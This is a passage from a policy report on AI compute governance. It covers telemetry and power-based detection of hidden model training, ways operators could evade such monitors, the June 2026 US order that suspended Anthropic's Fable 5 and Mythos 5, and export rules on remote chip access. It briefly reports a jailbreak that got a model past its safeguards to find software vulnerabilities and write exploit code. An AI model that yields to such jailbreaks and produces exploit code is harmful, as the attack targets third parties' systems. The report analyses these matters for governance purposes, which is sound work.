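A customer could also divide a training run between several companies, so that each sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a report. They advise companies to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation used. A customer who trained for two weeks with one company and then continued with another could stay below the limit on total computation at both, but its unusually large cluster would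 still stand out. These records are more useful if companies share them, and they don't cover chips the state owns.

### Telling training from inference

To find out how a customer used its chip-hours, the provider has to distinguish training from inference without reading the code. The two differ in how much power a chip draws and how it uses its memory, whatever the text is about, because training has extra stages. Both pass data forward through the model, but training also runs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

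Older studies had some success with this. Heim and colleagues describe programs that told apart AI workloads from ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Researchers published four more relevant experiments in 2026.

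In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce can reveal model training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). They recorded nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was, during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the stretches that contained no training.

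That false-alarm rate would be a problem in daily use. A day has 2,880 half-minutes, so a chip that only answered nurses would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and 758 such chips would set off about 67,000. A company would combine many readings before acting, and Rahman and Tajdari note that it could also set a stricter threshold. But the errors probably come mostly from a few unusual kinds of work, so a customer who does that work all day would keep triggering alarms however long the company watched.

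The method works well on new hardware. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the examples and tested the program on it, accuracy on ordinary work stayed above 99%. But the method depends on readings reported by software on the machine, so someone could falsify them. A cloud company that controls the machine's underlying software can protect the readings fairly well.

In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reported measurements taken from outside the chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second traces covered 17 open-weight models, in both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy,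 even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip waits on its memory. The 3% error rate counts all mistakes among the three groups, so it isn't the false-alarm rate for training.

A probe on every chip would be expensive, and the October study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), tested whether one meter for a whole data centre could detect training. When many chips train a model together, they compute, stop to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated data centres in which either training or inference took 90% of the power and smaller jobs took the rest. They tracked the rhythm with a method astronomers use to search for gravitational waves, which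 works even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of the simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day for an innocent data centre, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. By combining the results over whole days, Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The method needs only a modest meter, one that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

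Some harmless work produces a similar rhythm. A hospital system processing a large batch of records overnight, or a group of servers that only processes long prompts, may repeat the same steps on many chips at once. The power controls of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, also produce a slow rhythm. Inspectors could list such patterns for each data centre, but they would need access to the hardware.

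In the November experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead looked for any work that the operator had not declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle, and a program learned to recognise it and flag everything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference on the chip, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

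However, the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour answering prompts. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A health ministry would therefore have to declare each new application and have inspectors record it before clinics could use it without setting off alarms. The recordings would have to cover several days, because a monitor that used recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A mistake in setting up the monitor can also make it miss training without any warning, so inspectors would need to test it regularly by running training themselves.

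Kimpson also tried the two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One mistook every period of prompt processing for training. The other made that mistake for only 2.4% of those periods, but it missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. This was a hard test, because Kimpson's equipment and workloads differed from those Gargiulo and Kulp had used. But a cloud company would face the same difficulty with customers' unfamiliar software, and a clinic tool that sends long patient histories would spend much of its time processing prompts, which the first detector mistook for training.

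Detection can also fall well below all these rates when an operator deliberately disguises its training.

### From one chip to a national cluster

Large training runs should be easier to recognise on a cluster than on a single chip, because the chips have to stop and exchange results together. One A100 draws about 370 watts, and the rhythm of training changes that by only a few watts. In the published measurements behind the October simulation, a cluster's draw falls by about 30% during each exchange. On a smaller scale, Rahman and Tajdari's program detected at least 99.6% of the training that they spread over several chips, partly because of the traffic between the chips.

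But none of the four studies measured a cluster of hundreds of chips. The June tests used at most eight chips, while a 758-chip cluster would contain about 95 eight-chip servers. The two studies of supply current each used one H200 and leave open whether their detectors would work on other chips. The October study covers a whole data centre only in simulation. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The study's 1% false-alarm rate depends on the accuracy of that inference model.

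A national cluster would also do more kinds of work than any of these experiments included. Universities might fine-tune language models for Kinyarwanda while companies train small image classifiers, all with the supplier's permission. Detecting that these jobs were training would not help the supplier much, because it would want to know how large each run was. It would have to work out which chips were exchanging data, treat them as one job, and apply the formula to that job. Sixteen H100s that fine-tune a model for a week at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.5% of 10^24. The supplier could leave such a job alone and investigate one that occupied 500 chips for a month.

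*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that scored well. Inference also matters more as developers improve models by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A supplier that limits only training would leave that source of capability unrestricted, even if its detectors worked perfectly.

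On this evidence, a cloud company could probably notice a large, conventional training run on several hundred chips before it finished, because such a run lasts for weeks and the company has billing records, traffic records and power readings. It seems much less likely to catch a short fine-tuning job, which might use a few chips for a few hours and look like many other things customers do.

### Chips on the recipient's premises

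When a company delivers chips to a ministry's own building in Kigali, it loses most of these powers. It no longer receives billing records or carries the network traffic, and it can't switch the machines off. The state can connect the chips to others, sell them abroad or let a different agency use them.

Some buyers may already have moved chips on this way. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports a separate allegation that intermediaries smuggled Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Both allegations are against commercial buyers, and a government that wanted to divert chips would have more ways to hide it, since it controls its own customs service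 and can keep foreigners out of its buildings.

The simplest safeguard is inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires no new technology, so states could start immediately if the recipient agreed to let inspectors in. The count also provides the first number in the compute formula. But inspectors may have to visit small sites too, because improvements in distributed training could let a state combine several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips into one large run.

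A supplier could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kigali within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away, which would place it in or near Rwanda. Servers in several cities can narrow this down. The supplier learns roughly where the chip is without entering the building, which a government may find easier to accept than a visit. But a state that extracted the secret key could install it in another device, leave that device in Kigali and move the chip elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on the method.

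Even a perfect location check can't show what a chip is doing. To find out, inspectors could ask the state for a register of every job and check whether the jobs account for the available chip-hours. The 758-chip cluster has about 6.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of them at 40% utilisation. Inspectors would therefore have to account for roughly 90% of the year's chip-hours to rule out one such run, and for more if the state could train more efficiently. They could test the register by rerunning a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. The state would have to hand over its code and data for this, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this would be hard to achieve.

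A provider that meters electricity instead of relying on the state's own records could still miss hidden computation, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an A100 and found that this energy varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly with the number format. Even for 16-bit work alone, it varied by a factor of two. An operator can therefore run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for undeclared work.

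In the worst case, the operator declares enough 16-bit work to fill 42% of the time and uses the other 58% for 8-bit operations, which the A100 performs twice as fast. The hidden work then equals 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once, but a schedule constructed in the study still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When inspectors could rerun the declared work under the study's tightest conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times capacity. If that fraction also held for the 758 H100s, it would still leave room for about 1.4 × 10^24 hidden operations in a year. A power meter is therefore more useful for recognising the rhythm of training than for measuring the amount of computing.

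The detection methods used in the cloud also become harder to use. The state controls the software that reports a chip's temperature and memory use, so it could send false readings or replay old ones. Probes on the power cables avoid this, but inspectors would have to install them and protect them from tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which predates the 2026 experiments, judges that classifying a chip's work from its power use is probably difficult against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the state's code.

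Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about today's technology in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They consider an agreement to share chips workable now, but only if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but expect this to become possible with about five years of serious effort, for example by installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked. A supplier that ships chips before then has to decide how much undetected training it is willing to accept.

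Until then, the supplier relies heavily on what the recipient reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such reports help a government supervise private companies, but they are less reliable when the government owns the chips, because the state is then reporting on its own conduct. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could partly check the state's account. An engineer who worked on a model can explain its purpose, which chip counts and power readings don't show.

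## How can a state lose access to a hosted model?

A provider can suspend one ministry's account or withdraw a model from a whole country, and the provider's government can force such a withdrawal. The clearest case so far came in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems.

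Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

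Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

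Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

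These tests come from the company with the most to lose, but the government has published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that officials had assessed the risk themselves. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic and the government were already in conflict, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. The espionage group's use of Claude against European targets shows that the general fear was reasonable, but not that this jailbreak made Fable 5 more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

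Foreign governments had no part in this dispute. A state that had kept every promise to its supplier still lost Fable 5 when everyone else did, so good conduct alone can't protect a state from a cutoff.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer, which would have affected a ministry that used one of those clouds to keep its data in a particular region. Although nobody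 needed a licence any more, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other Mythos partners, including foreign ones.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague has exported it to the colleague's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency within the Commerce Department, can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

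Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says nobody had previously used these powers to cover every foreign person in every country.

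For 17 years, the agency's advice had been the opposite. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that the export rules did not apply to renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The company therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality, which is the information Anthropic lacked in June. The main exception was for providers who know their service will directly help with missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

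The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applies the same reasoning to finished software that foreigners, including foreign governments, use on an American server. However, it notes that such use might still export technology. DeButts (2014) counts this as the third opinion of its kind, and cloud companies have relied on all three.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the order's legal basis plausible but thinks it depends on what the government meant to control. The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but API users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The government could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use goes further than either argument supports, because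 most answers contain no controlled technology. To defend the ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The deemed-export rule applies only if the owner "releases" technology to a foreigner, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Commerce might reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. The essay responds by drawing a comparison with object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rule exempts it. The comparison is a good legal argument, but it may understate the practical risk, given the scale of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported. Even so, that risk would more easily justify restricting suspected distillers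 than banning everyone outside the United States.

Congress has also acted as if existing law doesn't clearly cover remote access. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) notes that BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department asking it to identify every authority it was relying on (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

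Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge therefore ruled on the government's argument that remote use is an export, and the government can use it again. A foreign ministry would probably have to rely on the provider or another American customer to challenge it in court, and a lawsuit would be slow to reverse a cutoff that takes effect in 90 minutes.

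### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's customers faced a milder restriction in the same month. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked for such a limit before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June.

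OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The company complied anyway because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a general release. After further government testing, OpenAI announced that everyone could use the model from 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes the administration as having approved the release, but a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. The official pointed out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June makes government testing voluntary and rules out mandatory licences.

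American companies are formally free to release their models, but they know what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress that his agency has "tools at our disposal" for companies that don't follow the voluntary process. A foreign state has even less certainty, because the government has not published the detailed framework that the executive order called for. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

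A delayed release does less damage than a withdrawal, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. But delaying every new model can put foreign users at a lasting disadvantage. This disadvantage matters most in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that a defender with an older one misses.

### How much did recipients lose?

The June order covered only the two newest models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, as Greenberg Traurig told its clients. The Rwandan triage app would almost certainly have kept working, because no health ministry could have rebuilt and tested a clinical tool around Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale. The order showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a country lost a model that its clinics had used for a year.

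The loss was probably more serious for the organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Close political ties did not guarantee an exemption. Four days into the cutoff, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative outlet Human Events, relayed a report that even the other members of the G7 group of large industrial democracies would not get the models.

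In response, a second law firm that advises international companies questioned in an article on Mondaq whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that can disappear after a sudden change of policy. States face the same risk. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends precautions against it, which most countries would find easier than building a rival to Claude.

The worldwide shutdown also gave foreign users some unintended protection, because American customers lost Fable 5 too and wanted it back. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can tell foreign users from Americans, it could obey a similar order without cutting off American customers. Foreign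 users might then lose access for longer, because fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

### Sanctions, prices and retired models

A company can withdraw service on its own initiative, including for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes programming software, and its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. A ministry could lose access in the same way if a competitor of the model's supplier bought the local company that runs the ministry's triage app.

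Three months later, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under a rule like that, a change of ownership could end a contractor's access even if its work for the ministry stayed the same. Companies also choose who gets their most sensitive models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made this choice themselves for their cybersecurity models until the government became involved.

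Sanctions can have a similar effect, and the best precedent involves office software. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 percent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara employees' access to email and the Teams messaging service in India, where EU sanctions have no legal force. Nayara said it had paid for the services in full and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

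The case shows that rules made outside the provider's home country can also cut off a service. Microsoft does business in Europe and had to consider its legal risk under European rules, so an Indian company lost access. The same could happen with a hosted model if its provider had customers or offices in a country that imposed sanctions on the recipient. American sanctions can apply more directly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that those against Russia already cover certain cloud services, though American law limits the use of sanctions against "informational materials", and lawyers could argue over whether a model's answers qualify.

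Nayara also recovered fairly quickly, partly because it could go to a local court and partly because email is easy to replace. It moved its staff to an Indian email provider during the dispute. A health ministry can't replace the model behind a clinical tool as easily, because it would have to check that the new one gives safe advice.

Access can also become unaffordable. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If 14,000 Rwandan health workers each asked 20 questions a day, with 1,000 tokens in each question and 700 in each answer, the bill would be about $7,300 a day, or $2.7 million a year, and more if the model reasoned at length before answering. Luna, the cheapest version, would cost a fifth as much. A ministry that starts with free credits may face a large bill when the credits run out, even if the provider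 hasn't raised its prices. It could move to a cheaper model, but would first have to test whether that model handles Kinyarwanda and medical questions well enough.

A provider can exclude some customers by changing its terms, without closing their accounts. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A ministry whose rules require immediate deletion could use Anthropic's older models but not Fable 5. After the June dispute, Anthropic also added a stricter safety filter, which blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases but wrongly blocks harmless programming requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A government software team that regained access on 1 July would thus have found the model somewhat less useful than before.

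Finally, providers retire old models, usually because they want the computing power for newer ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. That is long enough to change the model's name in a program, but it may be too short for a clinical trial of the replacement. Retirement also weakens the fallback that worked in June, when older models stayed online. Providers will retire those models next, so a state that can't get new models will eventually lose the old ones too.

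### Would a second supplier help?

A state can reduce these risks by arranging a substitute in advance. How well the substitute works depends on the cause of the cutoff.

| Cause | Older model from the same provider | Second American provider | Provider from another country | Open-weight model on the state's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order against one new model | Works | Works, though its newest model may be restricted too | Works | Works |
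| Provider closes the account | Fails | Usually works | Works | Works |
| Provider retires the model | Works for a time | Works after testing | Works after testing | Works |
| Broad US sanctions on the state | Fails | Fails | May work | Works while the chips last |

A second American provider would have been useful in June, because GPT-5.5 remained available when Fable 5 did not. But from 26 June to 1 July, most foreign customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Using two companies under the same government protects a state well against a commercial dispute with one of them, but poorly against that government's policy. A provider from another country spreads the political risk, though it exposes the ministry's questions to a different government and may depend on American chips or cloud services.

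An open-weight model is the only substitute in the table that no provider can withdraw. The state still needs somewhere to run it, and renting chips can make the state dependent again, because the United States also restricts remote access to computing hardware. The hardware must also handle the full load. If the 280,000 daily questions in the pricing example all came within an eight-hour working day, the model would have to generate about 6,800 tokens of answers a second. A small model could probably do that on modest hardware, while a very large one would probably need several eight-chip servers. A ministry could save money by planning for a reduced service, such as one that answers urgent questions first.

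An open-weight substitute will usually be weaker than the best hosted model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the disputed cyber task, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on open-weight models, but Anthropic chose the comparison to show that the task was easy. A good open-weight model may handle triage advice, translation and office work well enough that patients and staff notice little difference, but a state that loses the strongest models may have no equivalent for cyber defence.

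Preparation matters as much as the choice of model. If the triage app sends requests through the ministry's own software, staff can redirect them to another model without updating every tablet. The ministry should also keep its instructions to the model, its medical examples and a set of test cases with doctor-approved answers. It can't move a fine-tuned version that exists only on the provider's servers, but it can fine-tune another model on the same examples. The ministry should repeat the tests whenever either model changes, and rehearse the switch while clinics can still go back to the original model if something goes wrong.

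## How can a state lose access to rented or purchased chips?

A state that falls back on an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and American export rules apply to most advanced AI chips wherever they are. Those rules used to cover mainly shipments, but since 19 November 2026 they have also covered who uses the chips over a network. A state can now lose computing power because of what other customers do in the same data centre.

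The change was aimed at China. After Washington restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and stopped Chinese companies from ordering through foreign affiliates in 2023, many of them rented chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to close that route. The rule is specifically meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

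### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but not neighbouring Rwanda.

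TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. The table uses figures from an article in National Law Review (2026).

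| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay well below it. If two Chinese companies rent 400 each, they have about 12.7 million TPP together, but each has only half of that. The law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), considers it unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several sites, because sites that share their work over a network count as one.

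A company that sells chips to a data centre has to obtain the centre's records of its checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. In export law, "knowledge" of a restricted use includes awareness that it is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A recipient state that runs a national data centre and rents out part of it may not want to tell a foreign supplier who uses its computers, but it could lose the next delivery if it refuses.

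The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could therefore still rent a large cluster in Virginia under this rule.

Developers that train large models have felt the first effects. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was already late, and that one source said the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both sources were unnamed and spoke soon after the rule appeared. By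 contrast, the founder of a Chinese education company said in the AFP report carried by The Korea Times that firms building applications on existing models had felt very little effect. A health ministry with a working triage app is more like those firms than like Moonshot, as long as the chips it already uses stay available.

### New licences for five countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not affect this requirement. BIS decides case by case, considering how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. A hospital in one of these countries could wait longer for a server, or not get it at all, because of how its government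 polices smuggling.

Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent don't need the licence if the supplier reports each month what it sold, how much and to whom. So an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian hospital can buy them. The exemption probably pushes these countries towards renting from American companies, which gets them hardware sooner but lets the provider cut off their access.

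The list could grow. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List, its export blacklist. Other countries have negotiated better terms. In July 2026 BIS approved licence-free deliveries of AI chips to the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there. BIS's *News and Updates* links the decision to the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise of matching investments in American data centres. Most recipients of AI assistance could not offer anything similar.

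### How the rule reaches chips already installed

Export law covers both the first shipment of an item and a later "transfer (in-country)", which can be a change in who uses the item, or for what, within the same foreign country. Under the new rule, a data centre makes such a transfer when it begins to provide restricted companies with more computing power than the threshold allows. It then needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale point out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

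Suppose a data centre in Nairobi has 2,000 H100s and rents half of them to African ministries and universities. It agrees to rent another 800 to a Chinese company that generates video. Those 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator must get a licence before the work starts. If it starts without one, BIS could restrict its future purchases, and the ministries would share the consequences. A state that rents chips could reduce this risk by asking for a contract term that keeps the operator's restricted customers below the licensing threshold.

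Operators that already provided large amounts of computing power to restricted companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. AnJie Broad stress that applying for one by then isn't enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad think they could also be fined or placed on the Entity List.

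BIS has gone further and argued that some of these rentals were always illegal. A 2023 rule requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads that to include any Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had already told operators to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. An operator that followed the earlier understanding could now face an investigation over chips it bought three years ago.

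That reading will be hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still attributed that position to the agency in January. The bill to give the agency clear authority over remote access has not become law. The November rule's licence requirement for shipping new chips is easier to defend because it is ordinary export control. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend, and WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would break by missing it. A court might narrow the rule, but an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery has a strong reason to comply before a court rules.

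### Does selling a model's answers count as access to chips?

A company in Singapore might rent chips, run an open-weight model on them and sell the model's answers to a bank in Shanghai. The bank never controls the chips, but they process its requests. How far the rule extends into the market for hosted models depends on whether this counts as giving the bank access to computing power.

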